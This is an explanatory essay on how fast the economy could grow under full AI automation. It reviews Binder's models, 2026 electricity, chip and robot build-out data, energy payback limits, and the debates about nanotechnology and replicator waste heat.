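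These estimates measure physical output, so they aren't directly comparable to economists' forecasts of GDP. At the self-reproduction rate, every industry grows equally fast, so the result, unlike GDP, doesn't depend on the price of steel relative to machines. A rate of 0.59 a year would mean far more factories, vehicles and weapons, but not necessarily GDP growth above the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

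None of these calculations gives the probability that such growth will happen. Grilo (2026) argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's own conclusion depends on full automation. Binder treats a forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and accepts that this prediction may be right.

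Growth could stay slow even with full automation if governments restricted the robots or their owners consumed most of the output. Any estimate of the probability of fast growth should account for those choices as well as for progress in AI and robotics. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows measures such as interest rates and capital's share of costs, reported no decisive evidence of an economic transformation.

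## How long the change from today's economy would take

A doubling time of one to two years applies to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, steel mills, machine shops and building sites. No rich economy has that mix today. Construction and machinery make up about 6% of US output, compared with 37% in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, total output would still take several years to double.

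Suppose an economy has 1,000 machines. Of these, 950 must keep making goods that people need, and each of the other 50 makes one new machine a year. (For simplicity, nothing wears out and materials are free.) If every new machine is used to make more machines, the machine-making industry doubles every year from the start. But it begins so small that the first year adds only 5% to the total, and the economy takes 4.4 years to reach 2,000 machines. It reaches 4,000 about a year and a half later, and 8,000 after another 1.2 years.

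### A formula for the start-up time

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a formula for this delay. Investors spend a fixed fraction f of GDP each year on building a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital, K, grows in two ways. It reproduces itself at the self-reproduction rate g, and the rest of the economy adds fY a year, where Y is today's GDP:

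dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. With v units of capital per unit of yearly output, this takes vY of capital. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f)

Suppose the growth rate g is 0.6 a year and the ratio v is three, roughly its value for the whole US economy. If investors put in a share f of 13% of GDP, gv/f is about 14 and the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If they put in only 0.1%, gv/f is 1,800 and the first doubling takes 12.5 years. Binder's estimates for the two cases are about five and twelve years.

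Investment has little effect on how long the change takes because the automated sector soon grows mainly by copying itself. If investment is cut 130-fold, the sector has to double seven more times, which adds about eight years at 1.2 years per doubling. Most of the output also comes late. Even with an investment of 13% of GDP, the sector produces only about a sixth as much as the old economy after two years, but nearly three-quarters as much after four.

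Binder treats 13% as an upper bound because that is the share of GDP that Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing. This bound is generous because most of that investment replaces things that have worn out, and the formula assumes that the old economy keeps producing as much as before. If investors could spare only 4% of GDP, the first doubling would take a little over six years.

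The value of v is wrong in the other direction. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its own output must produce at least 0.6 units of output a year per unit of capital, so its v can be at most 1.7. The national ratio is higher because it includes houses and roads. With a v of 1.5 and 4% of GDP, the doubling takes just over five years, so Binder's answer still holds after both corrections.

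### Following 71 industries

The formula treats all capital as interchangeable, but extra cement cannot make up for a shortage of transformers. Binder therefore also built a model of 71 US industries, each starting with the plants it has now. A model using the 398-industry tables from the self-reproduction rate calculation would have taken too long to solve.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its plants allow. New investment can use only what remains after industries have bought their supplies and replaced worn-out equipment, and households have consumed as much as they do today. Trade continues as it is now, so the country cannot import the extra machines. A computer finds the plan that takes the economy furthest along the path of fastest growth.

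Industries expand at very different speeds under this plan. Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity supply, are the slowest of the important industries. They are already a large part of the economy, so the planner has few spare resources elsewhere to redirect into them, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. Since every other industry needs energy, Binder uses utilities' output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

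| Output of utilities | Free labour, current hours | Paying for robots and computing, current hours | Paying for robots and computing, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on how long the economy takes to double for the first time, but running plants around the clock nearly halves that time. By the third doubling, the economy is growing almost as fast as its mix of industries will ever allow.

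These times assume that every new plant starts work as soon as its materials have been paid for. Binder estimates that the average delay would be 0.3 to 0.5 years if robots built factories at the best speeds achieved today. At emergency utilisation, this delay lengthens the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about four. The next table adds a limit on how much of its output the economy invests.

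| Share of output invested | Average construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Further time to second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

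Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second takes roughly half as long if the economy invests half its output, and about 60% as long if it invests 30%.

Investing more than about 70% of output would not speed up the change, because the industries that make capital goods could not expand fast enough to use the money. Without construction lags, an economy that consumed 80% of its output would still double its utilities in just under six years.

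Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts would not help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would need less of. Binder let the planner demolish them and reuse the components, which saved a few months at most, even assuming that an unrealistically high share of the parts could be recovered. People still use most of those buildings, and a house contains few parts that are useful for building a factory.

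### What the planner leaves out

A real economy has no planner who knows years in advance how many transformers it will need. Investors would have to infer this from prices. Binder expects them to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it. Higher prices would draw resources to where they were needed, but with more mistakes than the model allows. For example, a company might finish a robot plant and then wait a year for its electricity.

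The model also assumes that automated construction works well from the first day. Binder accepts that early projects would probably take longer and that investors might hesitate to commit so much money. On the other hand, the model starts from today's economy. If AI approaches full automation gradually, companies will have built many of the necessary chip plants, power stations and robot factories beforehand, which would shorten the transition.

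The model also assumes that every industry keeps its present methods, so the new electricity comes from today's mix of power stations. Switching to solar or nuclear power would give the slowest industry more to build, at a higher cost per unit, so the change would take longer than estimated in a country that wants to avoid fossil fuels.

### Electricity growth in 2026

The model covers what could happen after full automation. The current AI build-out gives some evidence of how quickly industry responds when money is plentiful, though people still do most of the building. Some of the limits it has run into are physical, because a chip plant takes years to build however much a company pays. Others are backlogs, such as turbine manufacturers having more orders than they can fill. Still others depend on permission from governments, regulators or neighbours. More machines would shorten the backlogs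 and might speed up building, but a town could still vote against a data centre.

The model's pace is far faster than anything now planned for electricity. The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 3.2 terawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to reach 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. At that rate, 3.6% a year, electricity use would double in about 20 years. Doubling it in five would require adding about five times as much as the IEA expects.

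Binder's model covers only the United States, where the gap is even wider. The IEA expects US power demand to grow by close to 2% a year (Crellin, 2026, *Global power demand to accelerate in 2026 and 2027, IEA says*), but doubling in four to five years would take growth of 15% to 19% a year.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their electricity use grew by 17% that year, and that of data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its later outlook raised this to 1,000, with AI accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

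On these projections, data centres will take about five years to double their electricity use, even though companies invested $565 billion in them in 2025 alone. In Binder's model, the entire electricity supply doubles in about the same time. The comparison is slightly unfair to Binder, because robots might build faster than today's contractors and the projection allows for commercial caution as well as shortages. Still, it suggests that doubling the whole supply in four to five years would require building much faster than companies do now.

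The most advanced sites have grown much faster than the average. The IEA tracks 93 data centres designed for AI, and Asianet Newsable reports that their estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. They should have about 50 gigawatts once finished. Seventeen gigawatts is about half a per cent of the world's average electricity use. An industry of that size can grow tenfold by outbidding others for turbines, electricians and transformers that already exist or are on order, but an entire economy can't grow this way because there are no other buyers to outbid.

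The IEA expects a far smaller change than an industrial explosion. It estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% by 2035, mostly in rich countries. This estimate assumes that AI makes existing tasks more productive and helps knowledge-intensive services most. Almost all of the difference from Binder's result comes from Binder's assumption of full automation.

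### Queues for power equipment and memory

Most of the delays that data centre developers complained of in 2026 were queues, and the best known was the queue for a grid connection. Asianet Newsable reports that developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more capacity than the grids can support. But the queues exaggerate real demand. The IEA does not expect developers to build all of these projects, and operators often request a larger connection than they initially need because they install their servers gradually.

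Some US developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from natural gas. The IEA calculates that sites without a grid connection need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand, because the power that AI servers draw can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, and because the sites need spare generators in case one fails. Developers also have to wait for gas turbines, since orders jumped by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers could not keep up. By April 2026, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects. The IEA expects these projects to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

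Transformers and the electronics that control power are also scarce, and newer data centres put more strain on them. By 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A few producers, notably in China, supply some of the materials these components need, so in a trade dispute, delivery could depend on whether governments allow exports rather than on how long buyers wait.

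An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply data quickly enough to keep it busy. This memory became scarce over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers know how to make more, but they need new production lines first. Advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, is also in short supply for the same reason. The IEA expects both shortages to continue for some years and would project higher electricity use by data centres without them.

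### Whether chip plants would be the bottleneck

Advanced chips come from fabrication plants, or fabs, which are among the most complex factories. A leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Its air has to be almost free of dust, and it depends on machines that only a few companies can make.

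These plants made one reader of Binder's first post doubt that physical capital could easily double every year. Binder, who posts as djbinder, thought money could expand such a small industry quickly enough.

The arithmetic supports Binder on cost. Suppose a fab takes three years to build and its owners spend the money evenly, so that the average dollar is spent a year and a half before the fab opens. In an economy that grows at 0.59 a year, this delay multiplies the effective cost of the fab by about 2.4. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy, so more expensive chips would hardly slow its growth.

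The reader was not convinced, because they doubted whether spending could expand such a complicated industry at all. Money can pay for 20 fabs, but each one needs specialised machines, and other specialised companies have to make the lenses, lasers and chemicals in those machines. The reader thought chips might become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling, when the economy would need 16 times as many. They also noted that chips could soon limit AI itself more than money or energy does. Even so, they did not expect chips to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

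The essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives better evidence that money could help, describing a "fab capex overhang". It estimates that NVIDIA made $200 billion of revenue in 2025 using about $6 billion worth of manufacturing plant owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. That revenue almost matched what the five largest makers of chip equipment had spent on research and plant over 25 years. The buyers of AI chips could therefore afford to pay for a far larger industry if they expected demand to last. High profits show that expansion would be worth a lot, but they don't show that it would be quick. A company that ordered a fab today would get no chips from it for at least two years.

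How soon a shortage would begin depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one server with eight H100-class chips does the work of about 130 people. About ten million such chips could then replace all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips were already equivalent to about 15 million H100s early in 2026. Existing chips would be enough for the first few years of the transition, if their owners stopped using them for other work.

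If matching a brain takes 100 times as much computing, replacing the same workers would take a billion chips, more than 60 times the existing stock. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the industry would need four and a half years to supply them. Waiting for those chips would delay the start of the transition by about as long as Binder's model allows for the whole first doubling. The uncertainty about how much computing it takes to match a brain therefore matters more than the arguments about how fast companies can build chip plants.

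Binder's model cannot settle the dispute because it treats computers and electronics as one of its 71 industries. Advanced chips are averaged with products like keyboards and car radios, so a chip shortage could be hidden.

### How quickly robots could follow

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

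Output has since grown quickly. Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and the market research company Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). They shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from robots that greet or guide visitors in theme parks, shops and other public places, not from factory robots.

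An ordinary market forecast gives about half a million humanoids a year by 2030. It comes from the research company Smart Analytics Global and appears in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). To find out how much faster production could grow, Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is almost unlimited. They give ranges for the yearly rate of production three years later:

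- 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if gear makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule.
- More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simple robots without dexterous hands.

Their scenario has humanoid production reaching about 200,000 a year when the shock arrives, which still looks reasonable. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, which would grow to a little over 200,000 at the nine-month doubling time they assume for late 2027.

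Much of the first year after the shock would go into building capacity. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, since Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, but only around 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff, so a shortage of people is unlikely to be the problem.

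Parts would be a bigger problem, especially the high-precision reducers that now limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Existing suppliers of torque sensors and joint-position encoders could support about 1.25 million a year, and suppliers of servo motors about 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière think that reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under a demand shock. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need accuracy only to a few micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Investment could end the shortage, though not in the first year.

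Individual industries expanded at this speed during the Second World War. Annual growth in US fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build from nearly nothing. In both cases the government redirected factories and materials from the rest of the economy. Binder's transition needs fast growth in metals, machinery, construction and power at the same time, so these precedents are stronger evidence for the robot forecast than for the transition as a whole.

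Binder finds the model broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's ranges. If annual production reached 5 to 10 million after three years and doubled during the fourth, the world would have at most about 15 to 30 million humanoids by the end of that fourth year. At the rate Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, it would have 4 to 9 million. Binder's figure of 20 million fits their more optimistic range.

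The match is weaker than it looks, because Binder's 20 million robots are all in the United States, while Denain and Rivière count the whole world's production. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, WAM reports. To follow Binder's path, the United States would have to import most of the world's robots or build its own supply chain, including the reducers, and factories there take more than twice as long to build. It would help that the robots need not be humanoid, since manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories, but capable robots could speed up the construction of later factories.

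### Permission to build

The United States may be unable to import the robots, however much factory space China has to build them. In late July 2026 the US government banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their components, citing national security and cybersecurity, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026).

Local opposition has had a similar effect on data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air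 pollution.

The worry about electricity bills is reasonable in some places. The IEA finds that a new data centre can raise prices where electricity is scarce, because the grid needs new lines and power stations. Where there is spare capacity, a data centre can lower prices by spreading the fixed costs over more customers. Governments can decide who pays for the upgrades, so better rules on charges might remove part of the opposition. Those rules would do less to address objections about noise or the loss of farmland.

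So far, these votes affect where companies build more than how much, because developers have proposed more projects than the grid can supply and a company that loses one site can often move to another. Sites would be harder to find for the transition in Binder's model. It would double the electricity supply of the United States in four or five years, adding many new mines, steelworks and machine plants as well as power stations. Many more towns would probably object to that than the few dozen that now object to data centres.

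Binder's results give a rough idea of how much delay the objections could cause. If half of output is invested, each extra half-year of average construction lag adds about a year and a half to the first doubling. A lawsuit that stopped work on half-built power stations would have this effect, because the materials would sit unused. Waiting for permits before construction would do less harm if companies could predict their needs and apply several years ahead, but few could do so in an economy changing this quickly.

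## The fastest growth that better technology could allow

Every growth rate so far assumes production methods that factories use now or used in the past, and even the best of these give a doubling time of several months. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (June 2026), Binder asked how much faster growth could be if decades of engineering progress improved the technology but it still relied only on physical processes that are already well understood. Binder began with energy, because every physical process uses it and the equipment that supplies it takes energy to make.

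### Energy payback as a speed limit

If a power source has an energy payback time of T years, an economy that runs on it can grow at a continuous rate of at most 1/T, so its doubling time is at least 0.69T. This minimum is shorter than T because new panels start supplying energy before older ones have produced as much as it took to make them. The limit would hold even if steel, robots and everything else cost nothing.

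Binder used input-output tables to calculate a similar payback time for each industry, which is how long the industry's capital would take to make as much of the industry's product as is used in replacing that capital, both directly and by suppliers. The table compares two versions of an automated US economy that runs its plants around the clock. One keeps today's energy sources, and the other replaces fuel with electricity from large solar farms.

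| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing hardware | 10 days | 10 days |

Today's power stations have a short payback time partly because the industries that build them run largely on fuel, so building them takes little electricity. In the all-electric economy, the solar farms also have to supply the energy that those industries now get from fuel. A payback time of 1.6 years means the economy cannot double in less than 13 months. When Binder includes the other industries, doubling takes 17 months, even without construction delays.

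Most published energy payback times for solar panels are shorter than Binder's 1.6 years. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about one year, depending on the location. *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021) gives a range for one typical rooftop system, from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. Part of the difference comes from how the energy is counted. Published figures usually credit a panel with all the fuel that a power station would have burned to supply the same electricity, and that fuel contains considerably more energy than the electricity itself. Binder counts only the electricity, because panels save no fuel in an economy that uses none.

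Storage could make the limit much tighter. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) estimates how much energy a Central European mix of 80% wind and 20% solar power would return over its lifetime for each unit invested. Without storage or backup, the mix returns 11 to 16 units. With enough of today's batteries to balance the load for 24 hours, it returns between 0.7 and 2.3, and a system that returns less than one never repays the energy invested in it. Beck presents these figures as benchmarks, not as predictions for a real grid. Central Europe has long, dark winter spells with little wind, whereas solar plants in a desert would mostly need to store energy for the night. Even so, a solar economy could not grow quickly with batteries like these unless its factories ran mostly in daylight.

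### The minimum energy of materials

Using less energy to make each kilogram of material would shorten the payback time, but the second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum, called the Gibbs free energy. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least 6.6 megajoules (million joules) per kilogram of iron. For aluminium, the minimum is 29 megajoules per kilogram.

The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. Smelting aluminium, for example, takes about 54 megajoules per kilogram. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires extra equipment, such as heat-recovery systems. Building that equipment also takes energy, so a factory that wastes less energy might still take longer to make up for the energy used to build it.

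Copper has more room for improvement in theory. The sulphur in its usual ore releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than extracting the metal requires, so the theoretical minimum energy input is below zero. But mills have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and crushing uses most of the energy.

Binder estimates that reducing every material in a solar power system to its theoretical minimum would shorten the payback time by only a factor of three or four. Most of the improvement over today's systems would have to come from using less material.

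### Solar panels that last one year

Manufacturers have already cut the silicon in their cells from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to two grams in 2024, according to an earlier edition of Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*. But most of a panel's weight protects it outdoors for 25 years or more, and such durability would be worth little in an economy that doubles within weeks.

Binder's plastic film with layers of perovskite therefore only has to last a year. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules. In a sunny place, each square metre would deliver an average of 40 watts, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

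The equipment needed to deliver that power takes far more energy to make. The next table shows the energy payback time for a system that stores electricity overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

| Part of the system | With today's energy use per kilogram | At the theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
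| Storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The panels take longer than 28 hours here because the system needs extra ones to make up for losses in the batteries and wires. The total would fall to 4.3 days if the factories stood beside the solar farm, and rise to 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away.

Energy storage is also physically limited, because chemical bonds determine both how much energy a material can hold and how much energy it takes to make. A battery therefore usually takes much more energy to build than it can store. Binder reduces the energy needed by using batteries that store energy in iron ore, which needs little processing. Even then, each megajoule of storage capacity takes 3.8 megajoules to build. These batteries would return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, which need about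 ten times as much material.

Two parts of this system are unproven. Laboratories have tested a key catalyst in the battery for only hundreds of hours, although replacing it with a simpler one would still leave the battery about 50% efficient. The film is less certain, because nobody yet makes this type of perovskite cell on a large scale. Binder assumes that mass-produced panels would turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, compared with the cells' laboratory record of 28%. The film would not have to last long, because even one that failed after three months would have worked through more than five doublings.

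### Counting the factories

A payback time of ten days would allow the power system to double every week if the factories that made it took no energy to build. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell, which takes 2.6 million megajoules to build. The cell makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, using about 62 million megajoules. After 16 days, it has used as much energy to make aluminium as it took to build.

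A smelting cell that lasts for decades produces so much metal that the energy used to build it is negligible per tonne. In an economy that doubled every 13 days, most equipment would be new, with an average age of only 19 days. Building the cell would then take almost as much energy per tonne of metal as the smelting itself. Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes, with help from the AI model Claude, and found that the power system could double in 13 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, doubling would take 32 days.

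### Why delays come to dominate

The 13-day figure assumes that every factory and solar farm starts working as soon as the energy for building it has been spent. With a delay, the growth rate g follows the same kind of equation as in the two-industry economy, but without wear:

g = a × e^(−g × lag)

where a is the growth rate without any delay and the lag is in years.

Suppose a is 35 a year, which corresponds to a payback time of about ten days. Without a lag, the system doubles every seven days. With a lag of six months, the equation gives a growth rate of 4.2 a year, since e^(−2.1) is about 0.12 and 35 × 0.12 is 4.2. The system then doubles every 60 days.

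Doubling the equipment's productivity, to a = 70, would raise the growth rate only from 4.2 to 5.2. Halving the lag to three months would raise it to 6.6. When the lag is longer than the doubling time, growth rises roughly with the logarithm of productivity, so shortening the lag helps more than raising productivity.

Binder's own figures for these lags are much shorter than six months. Most materials take hours to process, though a solar farm finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most factories take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest take up to five because their linings crack if heated too quickly. These lags lengthen the doubling time from 13 days to about 16. Even with up to 12 days of transport and waiting added at every step, the doubling time is at most about a month.

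The construction times are the weakest part of this estimate. They come from Claude and assume that robots work without interruption and always have the parts they need. If every plant in Binder's calculation took 168 days to build, like Tesla's Shanghai factory, the doubling time would be about a month. The case for a doubling time of weeks therefore doesn't depend on building factories in a fortnight, though it still requires replacing nearly all of today's delays, including permits, with continuous work.

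### Whether the rest of the economy could keep up

Faster growth in the power supply would not by itself make the economy double in weeks. When Binder made energy free in the model of today's industries, the growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limited growth. Binder expects that mining and smelting could also become much faster, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and need precise manufacturing. The 16-day figure is therefore a limit on the power supply, not an estimate for the whole economy.

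Some of the improvement could come from experience. A learning curve describes how a product's cost falls as the total amount ever made rises. Solar panels become about 27% cheaper each time that total doubles, according to Philipps and Warmuth. In a Forethought study, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They cite a figure of three doublings for the economy as a whole.

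If every three doublings of output halve costs, and the doubling time falls in proportion, shortening it from a year to 16 days would take nearly 14 doublings of output. Only 13 doublings separate today's energy use from all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so practice alone would probably not make industry that fast before it reached that limit.

Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about robots, calculating that the doubling time could fall below a day before the Earth had as many robots as it could support. Robots and perovskite films have more room to improve through production experience because so few robots and so little film have been made. Steel and aluminium lack this advantage because industry has already made billions of tonnes of them. An economy that doubled in weeks would also need new ways to make these metals, so it would depend on research as well as experience.

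That pace could not last long. At one doubling every 16 days, energy use would grow 64-fold in about three months, enough to reach the heat limit if the energy came from fusion.

### What living things prove

Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to estimate the fastest possible growth. Some bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days. In warm conditions, a fly grows from egg to adult in a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become about 200 flies in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Rats, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks to double.

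Animals such as fruit flies show that a body with muscles, senses and a brain can form within days, at ordinary temperatures and from common elements. But a fruit fly eats food in which other organisms have already concentrated the energy and materials it needs, whereas an economy would have to collect its own energy and refine its own ore.

Plants and algae are a better test of the energy limit than solar panels. One reader of the Forethought study argued that the payback time of solar panels would limit growth. Another replied that duckweed can double in a day or two. The fastest microalgae double every couple of hours in good conditions, so sunlight can power much faster growth than today's solar panels allow. But Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or form large, stable structures.

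None of these organisms makes chips or motors. A motor needs metal wire and usually magnets, and a chip needs extremely pure silicon and very precise equipment. Organisms do not smelt metal or purify silicon, so their doubling times do not include the time these steps take. Davidson and Hadshar recognise part of this problem. They suggest that fast-copying machines could multiply first and then switch to building more complex ones, but it is unclear how long the second stage would take. They also point out that people cannot program a fruit fly the way they program a computer.

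Another reader fairly objected to using animals as an upper limit on growth, because evolution need not have found the shortest possible doubling time, just as a cheetah's speed does not limit how fast a machine can travel. Flies and rats also spend energy finding food and avoiding predators, which machines in a factory would not need to do.

### Why smaller machines are faster

Small organisms usually reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. Machines benefit from small size too. If a robot arm is a fifth as long but moves at the same speed, it finishes each movement in a fifth of the time.

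One reader of Binder's series used this effect to estimate how quickly a small machine shop could copy itself. At ordinary size, the shop would double in about a year. The reader then assumed that the machines were a fifth of the normal size, ran day and night, and were less durable, which reduced the doubling time to about five weeks. The estimate is rough, and the reader noted that ovens, heat flow and electric motors do not speed up in the same way. A miniature economy would also have to build larger machines eventually, because most of what people want is not miniature.

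### Molecular nanotechnology

The smallest possible machines would have parts made of individual molecules. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed their physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). The machines would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that the molecules bonded where the designer wanted. According to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), Drexler calculated that such a manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. The fastest bacteria take about as long to divide.

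The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work. A chemical reaction depends on the positions of many atoms at once, and Smalley thought there was no room for enough mechanical "fingers" to control them all, and that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving.

Drexler replied that the proposal did not need such fingers, and pointed out that living cells already build molecules to precise instructions. The two continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes can guide reactions precisely but said they need water, which rules out many materials used in industry. Drexler answered that the proposed factories would bring reactive molecules together with conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes. Smalley still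 doubted that mechanical motion could control enough of the chemistry.

Cells show that molecular machines are possible, but they do not show that such machines could build hard, dry materials such as diamond in the way Drexler proposed, or do it quickly.

Later critics focused on how such machines would behave. The physicist Richard Jones argued that heat constantly shakes objects of this size, that their surfaces tend to rearrange themselves, and that friction could be severe. These are problems mainly for rigid machinery, since cells use soft molecules that work with the constant motion. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing, and called for experiments. Drexler calculated his figure of 1,000 seconds for a technology that nobody has demonstrated, so it is weak evidence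 for how fast an economy could grow.

Even if the machines worked, sunlight would limit them to a much slower pace. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules of heat. A machine that built its own mass in 1,000 seconds would therefore need 100 kilowatts per kilogram, as much as 2,500 square metres of Binder's solar film would supply. If the machines also made the film, at 100 grams per square metre, the film would take about three days to collect the energy used to make it.

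More efficient chemistry would help, but turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, so a diamond film of the same weight would need almost a day. A thinner film could be faster. Binder concludes that nanotechnology could not avoid the overhead of storing electricity and sending it long distances, so an economy that did both would still take weeks to double. If the machines did everything locally, the energy limit alone would not rule out a doubling time of several days.

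### Waste heat from fast replicators

Freitas examined the risk that self-copying machines could escape control and consume living things for carbon and energy. At first, their number could grow extremely fast because a small mass of machines releases little heat. The last few doublings would involve far more material and heat the whole planet.

Freitas calculated that if the machines released 100 megajoules per kilogram, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere while warming the Earth by only about four degrees. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect. In one example, the machines at first copy themselves every 100 seconds, but heat starts to slow them when they have consumed about 0.001% of the biosphere. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months.

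The calculation leaves out the greenhouse effect, which would slow the machines further at any given temperature. It also assumes that the Earth's surface radiates heat about as well as soot does. Freitas estimated that a more realistic assumption would lengthen the final doubling by about 40%. But Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry could reduce the heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would make the final doubling a thousand times faster. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

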